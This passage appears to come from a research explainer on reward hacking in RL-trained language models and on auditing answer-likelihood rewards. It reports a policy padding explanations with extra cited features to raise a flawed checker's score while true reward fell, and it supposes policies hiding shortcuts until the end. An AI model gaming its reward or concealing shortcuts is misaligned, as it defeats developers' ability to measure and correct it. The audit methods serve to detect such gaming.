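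The policy learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a repeat. The explanations used fewer words, so a length check would have missed the padding. After 150 updates, the flawed checker's score was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905 from the same start, so the task was learnable.

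The 0.940 score comes from held-out cases, under rules the policy never trained on. Testing on new questions therefore doesn't reveal a flawed score if the same checker grades the responses. An answer-likelihood reward likewise fails to detect unsupported statements of the answer.

How much the sufficiency checker reduced true reward depended heavily on the setup. In the original runs, the average loss compared with exact training was 0.218. In ten runs on a second implementation, the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and seven were more than two standard errors from zero. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference but could not confirm any of them.

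They also tested each checker before any training, using texts of known quality. The selection error is how often a checker prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency checker and 0.504 for a checker that looked only at the decision, which is no better than chance. A developer could test an answer-likelihood scorer the same way, using pairs such as a sound derivation and a bare statement of the answer. This would show before training whether the scorer often prefers the bare statement.

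### An audit of saved traces

An audit requires the developer to save the starting weights and several responses to each of a few hundred questions before training. Some of these questions stay out of the training set. At each checkpoint, the developer must also save the weights and new responses to the same questions.

The first step is to rescore both sets of responses with the starting, lagged, current and separate scorers. The starting and current scores separate the effect of the text from the effect of drift, as described earlier. The lagged copy helps show when the drift happened. If it scores the old responses almost as high as the current policy does, most of the drift happened some time ago.

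Drift in the scorer can change rankings without showing up in averages, so the developer should also count how often the starting and current scorers rank two responses to the same question differently.

*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) is a good example of using separate scorers. It tested whether a model's forecast of the rest of an equation made the true ending more likely, using 1,363 equations from recent papers. Two scorers of very different sizes, from unrelated companies, both scored the forecasts above the same amount of ordinary text from the paper. As a harder control, Ranard fine-tuned a scorer to predict endings without any forecast. GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this control, but GPT-5.4 nano's didn't. Ranard notes that the controls wouldn't catch a text that combines a real forecast with wording tuned to the scorer.

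Even when scorers agree, the gain may have come from a response stating its answer early. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave parts of one model's reasoning to other models and forced them to answer. On AIME problems, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the reasoning stated the answer. When the other models could continue reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point. So a useful extra test is to cut a response just before it states the answer and let another model continue. If that model does better than it would from the question alone, the earlier steps contained real progress.

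The second step is to remove sentences that state the answer from both old and new responses, then score what remains with the starting copy. Both sets need this because removing the conclusion from a sound solution also lowers the answer's likelihood somewhat. The loss can be small. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) deleted such sentences, which made up 3% to 11% of the words, and the accuracy of a model reading the remainder hardly changed.

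It is hard to identify the sentences that give away the answer. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), 60% to 80% of rewritten solutions contained the correct answer as a separate number, often because it came up as an intermediate result. Deleting every sentence with that number would remove real working. Even careful deletion can leave the answer implied, for example by "one more than 203". Lee and colleagues' answer-first rate is easy to measure alongside this test, since it only requires finding where the answer is first stated.

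The developer can check whether the score depends on the reasoning by replacing it with reasoning of similar length from other questions, as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) does. If the answer stays just as likely, the policy isn't using what it wrote. This test resembles the corruption tests of Viteri and colleagues, and reasoning that merely states the answer would pass it.

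The third task is to track accuracy on the held-out questions. The policy should write its own answers, and a reliable checker should grade them. Open-ended questions are better than multiple choice. With 300 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so detecting small gains requires a larger set. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish derivations from the guesses and searches that Ren and colleagues counted.

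The table shows the patterns to expect in three hypothetical runs, in each of which the logged reward rose by 1.0. The likelihood rows show the change in mean log answer likelihood since the start of training.

| Measurement | Scorer drift | Early answers | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, new responses (the logged reward) | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Current policy, old responses | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
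| Lagged copy, old responses | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Starting copy, new responses | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Separate model, new responses | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Starting copy, new responses, answer statements removed | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Held-out accuracy, percentage points | 0 | 0 | +6 |

The separate model's row compares that model's scores for the new and old responses. The row with statements removed compares edited new responses with edited old ones. The other likelihood rows use the starting copy's score for the old responses as their baseline.

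Real runs will mix these patterns, and some will resemble a pattern that doesn't match their actual cause. A policy that learns a terse style may produce text that the starting copy can't use to predict the answer, so the likelihood rows resemble drift even though held-out accuracy rises. A policy that gets better at guessing can show the early-answer pattern and still gain accuracy. An invalid argument that makes the right answer likely under every scorer, without stating it, could pass the whole audit, so someone still has to read a sample of the responses.

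If a developer adds a successful test of the answer's timing to the reward, they can no longer use that timing as an independent check, even if the training goes well. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high truncation scores would teach the policy to hide its shortcut until the end, though they haven't tried it. The closest experiment, in which Gai and colleagues rewarded late certainty, went well.
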